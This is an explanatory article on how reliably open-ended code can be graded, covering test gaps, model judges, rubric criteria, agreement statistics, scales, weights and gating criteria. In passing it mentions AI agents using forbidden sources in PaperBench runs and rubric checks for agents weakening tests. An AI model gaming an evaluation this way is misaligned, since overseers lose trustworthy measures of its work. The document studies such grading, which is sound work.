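# How reliably open-ended code can be graded: graders, rubric weights and very easy tasks

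## From a program to a score: the parts of a grading process

Grading open-ended code means scoring a computer program written for a task that has many acceptable answers. Someone who asks for a tool that counts the words in a file leaves open whether "don't" is one word or two, what happens when the file is missing, how to divide the code into parts, and how much to explain in comments. Two competent programmers would choose differently, and both programs could be good.

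Researchers and companies grade such programs mainly to compare the systems that wrote them. These systems can be language models, software agents built around them, or people. The grader can also be a person or a language model, and a language model that grades is called a model judge. Model judges have spread quickly. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) counted 42 studies that used them on software, one from 2023 and 26 from 2025 up to August. Most of the 42 dealt with generated code.

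### What tests leave open

The usual way to grade code is to run it. A test feeds the program an input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests are easy to repeat and leave little room for opinion, but they can be wrong in two ways. A faulty program can pass because no test covers the case in which it fails, and a sound program can fail because a test requires something the task never mentioned, such as the exact wording of an error message. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, calls the first error a false positive and the second a false negative. The more acceptable answers a task has, the more likely a test written for one of them is to reject another.

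Both faults are common in practice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark whose 731 public tasks come from the change histories of real software projects. An automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 tasks (27.4 percent of the benchmark) as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed every flagged task and marked 249 (34.1 percent) as broken. The engineers named thin tests as the most common problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, while the agents did so for 4.1 percent. Even deciding whether a test is good enough takes judgement, and reviewers differ on it.

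Better tests would fix those faults, but they would not help with properties that have no effect on what the program does today. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in C++. The task was to extend a function that adds two numbers so that it would handle four numeric types. Of 23 model configurations, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type instead of a single generic definition. Both versions pass every test, but the copies fail a second, structural check because each new type will need another copy. Across the benchmark, 64 of 483 outcomes (13.3 percent) passed all the tests but failed the structural check. A C++ programmer could argue that four one-line copies are plainer than a template, though, so the check measures conformity with its designers' idea of maintainable code.

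The gap is wider for refactoring, or restructuring code without changing its behaviour. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses an average of 18 tests and 17 yes-or-no checks per refactoring task. A model judge applies the checks. On the tests alone, every model would have passed 60 to 80 percent of the tasks. Pass rates on the mandatory checks were about 15 to 40 percentage points lower, often because the model had left obsolete definitions in place or had not finished removing duplicated code.

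In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers judged roughly half of the test-passing patches from AI agents of 2024 and 2025 unfit to merge. They accepted only 68 percent of the human-written patches that their projects had merged years before. Human review therefore finds problems that tests miss, but reviewers also disagree with each other.

### One program from task to total

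In an invented example, two systems are each asked to write a program that reads a text file and prints how often each word occurs. One writes program A and the other writes program B. Chance already affects which programs get graded, because a language model that receives the same request twice will usually write two different programs. For this reason, Lu and colleagues run each model five times on every task and average the results.

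The grader needs a rubric. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a paper about open-source grading software, defines a rubric as a scoring instrument made up of criteria and descriptions of better and worse performance. A holistic rubric gives one overall score, while an analytic rubric gives a separate score for each criterion. A criterion may be binary (met or unmet), ordinal (ordered levels, such as 0 to 10) or nominal (unordered categories, such as types of error). The rubric for the word counters is analytic and has four criteria, each scored from 0 to 10: correctness, handling of bad input, readability and documentation. These cover both functionality and quality, the two groups into which He and colleagues sort the criteria commonly used for generated code.

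The grader then gives verdicts, which are decisions on single criteria or on single comparisons between programs. Tests can supply some verdicts, and in the word-counting case they could mostly settle the one on correctness. For the others, a person or a model has to read the program. The Autorubric software asks a model judge about each criterion in a separate call, so that a good impression of the comments, for example, does not influence the verdict on error handling. With three judges and four criteria, each program requires twelve calls.

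The last part is the weights, which set how much each criterion counts. The total is the sum of the criterion scores, each multiplied by its weight.

| Criterion | Weight | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Handling of bad input | 20% | 6 | 9 |
| Readability | 15% | 9 | 7 |
| Documentation | 15% | 9 | 6 |
| **Total** | 100% | **8.90** | **8.75** |

A's sum is 5.00 + 1.20 + 1.35 + 1.35 = 8.90, and B's is 5.00 + 1.80 + 1.05 + 0.90 = 8.75. Correctness has half the weight but doesn't affect the difference, since both programs count the words properly. A scores 0.60 lower than B on bad input and 0.75 higher on readability and documentation combined.

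Many rubrics add a gating criterion, which a program must meet regardless of its other scores. FrontierCode calls these criteria blockers, and a program that fails any of them gets zero. In one FrontierCode task, all warnings had to go through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, but using the function properly for long warnings was a blocker. If the word-counting rubric required at least 7 for bad input, A's total would be 0 instead of 8.90.

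Scoring one program at a time, as in the table, is pointwise grading. In pairwise grading, the grader sees two programs and picks the better one or declares a tie. He et al. also list a list-wise form, in which the grader ranks several programs at once. Pairwise graders don't have to decide what a 7 means and apply it consistently. But their choices don't show how good either program is, since one of two bad programs can still win. Pairwise grading can also hide the weights. A grader choosing between A and B must weigh A's clearer code against B's more reliable handling of bad files, and unless the instructions set the weights, each grader will use their own.

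A leads by 0.15 on the pointwise totals, which use a ten-point scale. It may not be the better program, because the lead depends on one set of weights, one round of verdicts and one task, and any of these could have been different.

### Error, reliability and validity

Grading error comes in two forms. Random error differs from one grading to the next and has no preferred direction, as when a grader gives the same readme file an 8 on Monday and a 9 on Thursday. Systematic error pushes the same way every time, as when a grader is always strict about comments. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, a paper on the statistics of repeated measurement, write each measured value as a sum of parts. In terms of grading, the score *x* that grader *j* gives to program *i* is

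*x*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *r*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ + *v*ᵢⱼ

where *μ* is the average over all programs, *r*ᵢ is how far program *i* truly lies above or below it, *c*ⱼ is the grader's bias and *v*ᵢⱼ is noise. With repeated gradings by the same grader the noise averages out and the bias stays where it was.

An experiment with school essays shows how large the bias can be. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 model judges score 977 Brazilian exam essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1000. The harshest and the most lenient judge differed by 219 points on average. Repeating the calls made a judge's scores more stable but no more accurate. The size of the effect may well be different for programs, but the arithmetic of averaging is the same.

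Whether a bias matters depends on how the score is used. If a grader deducts one point too many from every program's documentation score, A falls to 8.75 and B to 8.60. The gap between them is still 0.15, but A drops from a pass to a fail if the pass mark is fixed at 8.80. A bias towards something that only one of the programs has, such as long comments, also changes the gap between them.

Reliability is the extent to which scores or rankings would repeat if the grading were done again. Validity is the extent to which a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. A measure can be reliable without being valid. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly repeatable. They require a valid judge's verdict to stay the same after an edit that leaves the relevant quality alone, and to change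 after an edit that alters it. If that quality is a program's correctness, renaming a variable is harmless, while changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in a loop could make the program wrong. Chen and colleagues tested seven model judges on whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. With the judges set to a similar level of stability, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5 percent of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9 percent of the edits that mattered.

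Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a similar split in pairwise grading. Two of their model judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts when they graded the same material again, with a reliability of 0.95 or more. A check that only repeated the grading would have rated them among the best judges, but both were sensitive to the order of the two answers. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen the first answer half the time. Qwen's rate differed from that by 19 percentage points and Gemini's by 12.5.

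### Measures of agreement

Most evidence about graders is an agreement statistic, which compares either a grader with itself on a second occasion or different graders with each other. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a guide for medical researchers, distinguishes these two kinds of study. A grader's high agreement with itself is not evidence that it agrees with other graders.

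Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Its weakness is that graders agree on some items by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader gives each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues work through an example with two obstetricians and 20 heart-rate traces, and the same counts can be used for two graders deciding whether each of 20 programs handles bad input. Both graders say yes to 6 programs and no to 11, and only the second says yes to the other 3. They agree on 17 of 20, so *p*ₒ is 0.85. The first grader says yes 30 percent of the time and the second 45 percent, so *p*ₑ is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52)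 / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69.

The same 85 percent agreement can give a much lower kappa. If the graders had both said yes to 17 programs and disagreed on the other 3, with one grader saying yes to two of them and the other saying yes to one, chance alone would give 86 percent agreement and kappa would fall slightly below zero. Norman and colleagues report that 85 percent agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Part of that gap may arise because their percentage leaves out pairs that the humans called a tie. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two model judges grade research reports against yes-or-no criteria, the judges agreed on 78.5 percent of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53.

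Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose for any number of graders, and it works with missing verdicts and with ordered or numerical scales. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is also 0.69 for the 20 programs in the worked example.

The common measure of reliability for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, which Liljequist and colleagues describe as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. In code grading, the variance of interest is the real difference between programs, and the rest is grading error. The absolute-agreement version counts a constant difference between graders as error, while the consistency version ignores it. If one grader gives three programs 6, 8 and 10 and another gives them 5, 7 and 9, the consistency version is 1 and the absolute-agreement version is about 0.89.

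A rank correlation, such as Spearman's or Kendall's, measures only how closely two graders agree on the order of the programs. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse, and for those three programs it is 1. Ordinary correlation is also unaffected by a constant offset. The correlations between Sunkavalli's judges and the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, although the judges' average scores differed by as much as 219 points.

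The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the programs in the sample differ in quality. Suppose the random error in a score has a variance of 0.25. If the programs' true scores have a variance of 4, the coefficient is 4 / 4.25, or 0.94. If the programs are so alike that their true scores have a variance of only 0.05, the coefficient with the same error is 0.05 / 0.30, or 0.17. A high coefficient from a varied set of programs therefore does not guarantee that the graders can separate two programs as close as A and B.

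## How the criteria of a rubric are chosen and written

The rubric for the two word counters had four broad criteria. For one of them, handling of bad input, the grader was given only a name and a scale from 0 to 10, and had to decide which inputs counted as bad, what a good response would be and how many points to deduct for each failure. Rubric writers can settle most of this beforehand by listing what matters in the task, splitting the list into statements that a grader can check one at a time, choosing a scale for the verdicts, and trying the rubric on programs whose quality they already know.

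### Criteria written by experts

A request rarely mentions everything an experienced programmer would look for. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the company Surge AI that focuses on what requests leave out. It has 60 tasks, most of them set in companies' private production code, with requests as short as "Make this faster". Software engineers at staff level (a rank above senior engineer) or higher wrote the tasks and 1,287 criteria for them, with a median of 22 per task. Each engineer started from a place where a leading model had failed. About 68 percent of the criteria cover the work the request calls for. Another 25 percent cover plausible mistakes, such as breaking a neighbouring feature, and 7 percent give extra credit for going beyond the request.

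In one task, the user wants a typo corrected in a configuration file. Deploying the correction could replace a load balancer, the component that distributes incoming traffic, so the criteria require a warning first. If every criterion required a warning, the rubric would favour systems that warn about everything, so other criteria reward restraint. For example, users of a charity app wanted to split donations among several organisations, which the app already allowed. Claude Opus 5.5 found the existing code but built a second version anyway and got 267 tests to pass. The rubric gives credit for pointing out the existing feature.

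Splitting turns a broad concern into statements that are each about one thing. For the word counters, "handles bad input well" might become "if the file does not exist, the user learns that it is missing" and "an empty file produces an empty count, not a crash". The wording should not require a particular design. Surge AI keeps its real criteria secret, but Heiner and colleagues wrote a sample criterion for an imaginary request about incoming messages from partner companies. The user wants the program to report success even when processing fails, so that the partners stop resending. A solution meets the criterion if it keeps the failed messages somewhere safe or warns the user that they could be lost for good. In a note to the grader, Heiner and colleagues list several designs that qualify and explain that the outcome counts, however the program achieves it. Nearly all the real criteria have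 such a note.

With a yes-or-no verdict, the grader doesn't have to decide what a score of 6 means, but half-finished work gets either full credit or none. The sudo L7 grader can answer pass, partial or fail, but a partial is not counted as a pass in the published pass rate.

The last step is to test the rubric. A second engineer reviews each sudo L7 task, and several AI agents attempt it many times. The attempts show whether the task is solvable, whether the rubric covers the answers agents actually give, and whether its grades rank the attempts as an engineer would. For FrontierCode, published in June 2026, Lu and colleagues recruited more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects, who spent over 40 hours on each task. The team then tested the rubrics adversarially, calibrated them and reviewed them in several stages. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a short outside description,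 the maintainers' criteria cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, clean builds and style, and the project's conventions. These criteria apply to the submitted code, whereas the sudo L7 grader also reads the record of the agent's work and its final report to the user.

Graders can disagree even when the criteria are written carefully. On five tasks, two engineers graded the same attempts and agreed on 85 percent of 293 verdicts. Three candidate model judges each agreed with the first engineer on 85 or 86 percent. These figures may be somewhat high, because both engineers saw the models' verdict whenever all three models agreed. Agreement on single criteria also did not guarantee agreement on which of two attempts was better overall. The engineers chose the same attempt in 14 of 15 pairs, while GPT-6 Astra matched the first engineer in only 9. Fifteen pairs are too few to say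 how large that gap is.

### Criteria written by agents

Forty hours of a maintainer's time is a lot to spend on one task. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, gave the job to a language model. Working as an agent, the model searches a project's code, reads the relevant files and writes yes-or-no criteria under four headings:

- File change: the edits are small, sufficient and in the right place.
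- Spec alignment: the code does what the request asks.
- Integrity: the author has not weakened tests or made needless changes elsewhere.
- Runtime: the code implies the intended behaviour when it runs.

A model judge then applies the criteria to a patch (a set of changes to existing code) without running it. The researchers at Scale AI used the scores to choose among 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from Python projects. With patches from the model Qwen3-Coder, choosing at random solved 39.6 percent of the tasks, and choosing by rubric score solved 54.2 percent. Asking a judge directly whether each patch was correct solved 50.2 percent. Choosing a correct patch whenever there was one would have solved 65.6 percent.

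The agent wrote more useful criteria when it could read the project's code. When it had only the problem description, the share of solved tasks fell by 1.4 percentage points with Qwen3-Coder's patches and by 4.0 with Qwen3-32B's. In one case, the agent without access to the code asked for a change to "the kbd role implementation file", while the agent with access named the class and the file. A judge can check the more specific criterion more easily, but a judge following it would also reject a sound fix made somewhere else.

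The choice of agent to write the rubric also matters. The study scored the reference patches, the fixes that the projects themselves had adopted, and they averaged 0.87 out of 1 on rubrics by Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.67 on rubrics by Qwen3-32B. Clearer criteria were also easier to apply consistently. When the same judge graded samples of 100 criteria five times, its verdict changed at least once on 2 percent of the criteria by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9 percent of those by Qwen3-32B.

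### The repository-grounded rubrics study

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to measure patches rather than choose between them. Its authors work for Faros AI, a vendor, and propose the method for comparing coding agents on a team's own code, so they have an interest in its success. They have published the rubrics, the verdicts and a script that recomputes the results.

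Their agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the problem description and the code as it stood before the fix, without the project's history. The reference patch affected the rubric only through its length, which set a target for the number of criteria:

*N* = min(60, round(8 + *L*/12))

Here *L* is the number of changed lines, so a 24-line fix called for ten criteria, which was also the median number. The instructions told the agent to write only criteria that any correct solution could meet and that a reader could check from the changes alone. Each criterion had a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5.4 then judged each patch in a single call, without seeing the weights, and the score was the weighted share of criteria that the patch met. A rubric cost about 25 cents and each judgement about half a cent.

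The researchers tested the scores on 7,291 patches that fifteen systems had submitted for SWE-bench Verified and whose test results were known. Their main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), calculated separately for each task. It is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The mean was 0.826 over the 400 tasks that had both kinds of patch, with a 95 percent interval of 0.805 to 0.847. The rubrics ordered the patches perfectly on 27 percent of these tasks and no better than chance on 9 percent. The researchers had used some of the tasks to tune the agent's instructions, but this did not inflate the mean, which was 0.838 on the other tasks.

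The scores are less useful for separating passing patches from failing ones. Patches that passed the tests averaged 0.836 and those that failed averaged 0.513, but 17.9 percent of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing one. The 500 reference patches averaged only 0.814, with 59 meeting every criterion and 47 scoring below 0.5. A reference patch can lose points because a criterion requires something unnecessary, the patch has a real shortcoming, or the judge made a mistake. The averages do not show how much each cause contributes, and a score of 0.8 does not mean that a fifth of the work is missing.

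Rubric scores can also distinguish between patches that all fail the tests. Gerek and colleagues ranked the fifteen systems by the average score of their failing patches and compared this with the ranking by pass rate. The rank correlation was 0.968 overall and 0.914 on the 42 tasks that every system failed. The test records partly support these partial scores. Failing patches averaged 0.474 if they passed none of the tests that the fix was supposed to make pass, and 0.719 if they passed some. However, the average gap between a system's passing and failing patches shrank from 0.480 for the weakest system to 0.062 for the strongest. For the strongest system, which used Claude Opus 4.5 and dates from December 2025, a high score is therefore weak evidence that a patch works. Newer systems may well be even harder to grade this way.

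The repeatability experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the judge, using 100 tasks with four patches each. When the judge graded each patch five times with a fixed rubric, the standard deviation of its scores averaged 0.020. The agent then independently wrote three rubrics for each task, and the judge graded each patch five times with each rubric. The standard deviation of the three average scores was 0.081, about four times as large.

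In a larger set of 1,451 patches, replacing one rubric with another changed a patch's score by about 0.11 on average. It also changed how patches ranked within a task, with a Kendall's rank correlation of about 0.74 between rubrics, compared with 0.96 between repeated gradings with the same rubric. Mean AUROC varied less, ranging from 0.818 to 0.842 across the three sets of rubrics.

Regrading a patch with the same rubric therefore misses most of the variation in its score. A fair comparison of two patches for the same task requires the same rubric, but the result may still depend on which rubric the agent wrote. Experts' rubrics might vary in the same way, but the sudo L7 agreement study did not test this because both engineers graded against the same criteria.

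### Over-specification, omission and overlap

A criterion is over-specified if it demands something that the task leaves open. "Catches FileNotFoundError and exits with status 1" would be over-specified for the word counters, since a program could check for the file before opening it.

One case in the study by Gerek and colleagues had a useful criterion alongside over-specified ones. The task was to stop a default sort order from affecting how database queries grouped their rows in Django, a framework for building websites. One submitted patch also wrongly removed the effect of sort orders that a programmer had requested explicitly. The official tests missed this error, but one criterion caught it.

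Even so, the patch's score of 0.083, against 0.958 for the reference, overstates the fault. The criterion that the patch failed because of the error was worth 3 of the rubric's 24 points. Two others, together worth 6 points, described the reference patch's mechanism, and three more, together worth 7, covered behaviour that the patch arguably had. Without the two over-specified criteria, and with credit for the three disputed ones, the patch would have scored 0.50.

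Across the benchmark, patches that passed the tests scored 0.872 on average when they were written much like the reference and 0.777 when they were written differently. The gap was widest on the file-change criteria. Part of the gap could come from memory, because the tasks were public before the agent's model was trained and the model may have seen the official fixes. But the rubric scores did not depend only on similarity to the reference, since the AUROC for the differently written patches was still 0.763.

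Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 sort rubric judgements on 100 tasks into useful and less useful ones. For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, GPT-5 classed 54 percent of the failed criteria as useful, mostly because they identified a missed root cause or an unhandled special case. The other 46 percent were over-specified, redundant or in conflict with the task. These shares are rough because a model did the sorting and could see the reference patch.

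Tests can be over-specified as well. In another Django task, a very large year number made a form crash. Thirteen of the fifteen systems extended the existing error handling, which returns the user's input as text. The official fix instead returns "0-0-0", and the tests require this value even though the problem description never mentions it. All fifteen systems failed the tests. The rubric was biased the other way. It gave nine of the thirteen patches a score of 1.0 and the official fix 0.773, because the official fix does not return the user's input as text.

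A missing criterion is harder to find than an over-specified one, because reading the rubric doesn't reveal what it leaves out. A patch for Astropy, an astronomy library, scored 0.943 even though a stray line stopped one of the library's modules from loading. No criterion required the changed files to be valid Python, which a quick syntax check would have tested. To find such omissions, someone has to write down the requirements independently or try the rubric on programs that fail in unexpected ways, as sudo L7 does with its many attempts.

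Criteria overlap when they depend on the same fact. In the "0-0-0" case, the reference lost 5 of 22 points under two criteria that both concerned the returned text. A third Django task shows how overlap can magnify a judge's mistake. The fix was to change one default setting, which twelve systems did. Four criteria, worth 11 of 21 points, depended only on this line. Four of the patches contained nothing else, so they should have received the same score. Three got 0.76, but the fourth got 0.24 because the judge marked all four criteria as unmet.

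Writing more criteria does not solve these problems. Gerek and colleagues compared three ways of setting a rubric's length on 44 tasks from the documentation tool Sphinx. The rubrics averaged 10.4, 12.3 and 22.8 criteria, and the AUROC was 0.751, 0.754 and 0.754, respectively.

### Whether splitting helps

The evidence for writing criteria as single checkable statements is mixed. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared a single prompt containing the whole rubric with more elaborate methods. In the elaborate method for student essays and for chatbot answers to harmful requests, a model broke the original scale into weighted criteria and subcriteria. In the one for two biology benchmarks, the judge checked a list of required items, one per call. The table gives the average distance from the experts' scores,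 as a percentage of the scale, for a larger and a smaller judge.

| Material | GPT-4.1, whole rubric | GPT-4.1, split | GPT-4o mini, whole rubric | GPT-4o mini, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 14.6 | 25.1 |
| Biology questions | 12.0 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| Ordering DNA online | 3.8 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 13.1 |

GPT-4.1's grades were closer to the experts' on all four benchmarks when it used the whole rubric than when the rubric was split, though the difference for essays was negligible. Splitting seemed to help three of the five judges on the biology questions, all of them smaller models, including GPT-4o mini. But there were only 48 questions, so most of these gains could be chance. None of the benchmarks involved grading code, and the judges are now old. The experts who graded the essays gave one overall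 score on the original scale, which favours a judge that does the same. The comparison is therefore evidence against having a model break up an overall scale, but weaker evidence about criteria that experts write separately from the start.

*Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025) compares a general rubric for grading student programs with question-specific rubrics, which award marks for the steps of a particular exercise. On 150 solutions to algorithm problems, the correlation between a model's marks and human marks rose from 0.562 with the general rubric to 0.825 with the specific ones. On 80 answers to an object-oriented programming exam, the correlation did not improve (0.904 and 0.900). The paper suggests that the exam left little room for different approaches, so the general rubric was already sufficient.

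The question-specific rubrics had an advantage because the human graders had used them too. The rubrics for the algorithm problems covered several approaches, so an extra step identified which one the student had taken. To check whether two words are anagrams, for example, a student could count letters in one table, count them in two tables, or sort both words and compare them. Listing alternatives remedies over-specification, although a student who used a fourth method would still need a flexible grader.

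The same study distinguished the effect of splitting a rubric into criteria from the effect of grading each criterion in a separate call. On the exam, a judge that saw the whole list of steps and marked each one had a correlation of 0.912. When it saw one step per call, the correlation fell to 0.742 and its marks were on average 11.5 points out of 35 too low. The judge tended to give an isolated step zero unless the code met it completely, while the human graders had been more generous.

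This is a drawback of making separate calls, as the Autorubric software does. The judge in the repository-grounded study assessed single-statement criteria together in one call but gave a separate verdict on each. The student results favour that arrangement, but they come from one exam and a model that is no longer current.

### The length of the scale

For criteria with graduated scores, someone has to choose the range. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked twelve graduate students and six models to score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, on subjects such as toxic language, text summaries and chatbot answers. The average human and model scores agreed most closely on the 0–5 scale, with an intraclass correlation of 0.853, compared with 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

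The differences between the scales were modest. The average distance between the human and model scores was 11.1 percent of the range on the best scale and 12.2 percent on the worst. The best scale also varied with the material. It was 0–10 for chatbot answers and 0–100 for judging how similar two sentences are, although each benchmark contributed only 25 items. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so a 0–5 score could be as fine as a 0–100 score. The experiment therefore tested the range of the numbers rather than the number of steps. It included no yes-or-no scale and no benchmark devoted to code, so it doesn't settle whether criteria for code should be binary or graduated.

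A rubric's author should still use one scale throughout a comparison. After Li and colleagues converted the scores to a common range, each model's ratings of toxic language were nearly the same on all three scales, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.95. The average was lower, at 0.74, for chatbot answers, which are more like open-ended code because many different answers can be acceptable.

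## How weights turn verdicts into a total

Once a grader has scored every criterion, most rubrics combine the scores in a weighted average:

*X* = Σ *w*ₖ*x*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

Here *x*ₖ is the program's score on criterion *k*, *w*ₖ is that criterion's weight, and each Σ is a sum over the criteria. The weights for the two word counters add up to 1, so the division leaves their totals of 8.90 and 8.75 unchanged. The division matters when a criterion does not apply to a task. For example, a command-line program has no screen layout, so the grader leaves layout out of both sums and the other criteria share its weight.

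*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 129 tasks from people's sessions with coding agents. A model judge scores the results on eleven criteria in three groups, and the total weights accuracy at 50 percent, code quality at 35 percent and user experience at 15 percent. Applying those weights to the average group scores of models running in the agent software Claude Code puts MiniMax-M3 ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by 76.6 to 76.3. The published totals put DeepSeek ahead, by 76.9 to 76.6, probably because the weights shifted on tasks where some criteria did not apply. A reader who knows only the three percentages therefore can't always tell which of two close models came first.

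### Where the weights come from

People set most weights by judgement. *LLM-Based Rubric Grading for Programming Assignments* (2026) uses a rubric for student projects that gives 60 percent to correctness, 20 to maintainability, and 10 each to readability and documentation. Its correctness category includes error handling, which Shi and colleagues count as code quality, so the 60 percent in this rubric and the 50 percent in theirs cover different things.

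Shi and colleagues collected people's written reasons for preferring one program to another and counted the concerns they raised. Whether the functionality was complete came up in 58.5 percent of the explanations, whether the program ran in 33.8 percent, and robustness in 26.2 percent. These counts helped determine the rubric's criteria, but experts set the weights by judging how much each kind of defect hurts users. Implementing the request got a weight of 22.5 percent, running properly 20 percent, and robustness 10 percent. The counts would have been poor weights, because how often people mention a fault depends on how common it is as well as how serious it is.

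Few experts could justify a weight of 22.5 percent over one of 20 percent. Coarse levels require less precision from them, as in the repository-grounded rubrics, where each criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3. In a flat list like that, however, how much a topic counts also depends on how many criteria cover it. Three minor criteria about comments, with a weight of 1 each, count as much as one essential criterion with a weight of 3.

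A tree-structured rubric avoids this problem. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. With help from the papers' authors, it divided each job into parts and subparts, ending in 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, or about 416 per paper. Each part's score is the weighted average of the parts directly below it, and the weights reflect importance relative to neighbouring parts, regardless of difficulty. Suppose a rubric has two main branches with weights of 2 and 1, and the heavier branch has four equally weighted requirements. Each requirement is then worth 2/3 × 1/4, or one sixth of the total. Splitting each of the four into two equal requirements reduces the value of each to one twelfth, but the branch is still worth two thirds. A trivial requirement can still take weight from its neighbours, but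 not from the rest of the tree.

Weights can also come from data. *Estimating the Reliability of Composite Scores* (Qingping He, 2009), a review for England's exams regulator, describes three methods. An examiner can give more weight to difficult items, which rewards candidates who master them. An examiner can also give more weight to the components with the most reliable scores, which reduces the error in the total. The third method uses regression to find the weights that make the total the best predictor of some outside measure of quality. For code, that measure might be whether a project's maintainers would accept the program.

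Choosing weights to maximise reliability can remove something the rubric was meant to measure. Suppose that tests grade correctness with a reliability of 0.95, people grade readability with a reliability of 0.50, and the two scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.2. With equal weights, the formula in the review gives the total a reliability of 0.77. Reliability is highest when readability has a weight of only about 2 percent.

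Regression avoids that problem but needs a lot of data. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, says it needs 15 or 20 observations for each weight, and that with fewer, equal weights predict new cases better. Fitting weights for the eleven criteria in Trace2Eval would take about 165 to 220 programs that someone had also judged independently, which is feasible because the same criteria apply to many tasks. The median rubric in sudo L7 has 22 criteria for a single task, so fitting its weights would take 330 to 440 attempts at that task.

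### Offsetting faults and gating them

A weighted average lets strengths offset faults, as program A's clearer code and better documentation offset its weaker handling of bad input. Many users would accept that trade, but not a well-documented word counter that deleted the file it was reading. Gating criteria are meant for faults of that kind.

A large weight can partly replace a gate. If a yes-or-no criterion has more than half of the total weight, any program that meets it will outscore any program that does not. But only one criterion can have that much weight, and a program that fails it can still get nearly half marks.

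Gates make the total depend heavily on single verdicts. If another grader gave program A a 7 instead of a 6 for handling bad input, its total would rise from 8.90 to 9.10 without a gate, but from 0 to 9.10 with a gate at 7. Wrongful failures also become more likely as gates are added. If a grader wrongly fails a sound program on 5 percent of gating verdicts, and the mistakes are independent, 19 percent of sound programs will fail at least one of four gates. It makes sense to keep gates for faults that a grader can establish with near certainty, preferably with a test, and to grade doubtful cases again.

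PaperBench lets points on some requirements offset failures on others, but it also has two gates. If an agent doesn't supply a script that reruns its experiments, its submission scores zero on every requirement about running the code or matching the paper's results, though it can still earn credit for code that looks correct. If an agent uses a forbidden source, such as the original authors' code, the whole score becomes zero. Starace and colleagues applied this penalty to 10 of 646 runs. When a gate affects only the part of the rubric that depends on it, the score still reflects the rest of the submission even if one file is missing.

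### Nominal and effective weights

A criterion's nominal weight is the one written in the rubric, such as the 50 percent for correctness in the word-counting example. Its effective weight is the share of the variation in total scores that the criterion accounts for.

The formula for the effective weight follows from the weighted average. Take weights that add up to 1, so that *X* = Σ *w*ₖ*x*ₖ. The variance of the total is its covariance with itself, and because the total is a sum, this covariance splits into one part for each criterion:

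var(*X*) = cov(Σ *w*ₖ*x*ₖ, *X*) = Σ *w*ₖ cov(*x*ₖ, *X*)

Dividing both sides by var(*X*) gives shares that add up to 1. The share of criterion *k* is its effective weight:

*e*ₖ = *w*ₖ cov(*x*ₖ, *X*) / var(*X*)

If every program gets full marks on a criterion, or every program gets zero, *x*ₖ is constant. A constant has zero covariance with anything, so the criterion's effective weight is zero however large *w*ₖ is.

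Two more invented word counters, C and D, make the effect easier to see.

| Criterion | Nominal weight | A | B | C | D | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Handling of bad input | 20% | 6 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 88% |
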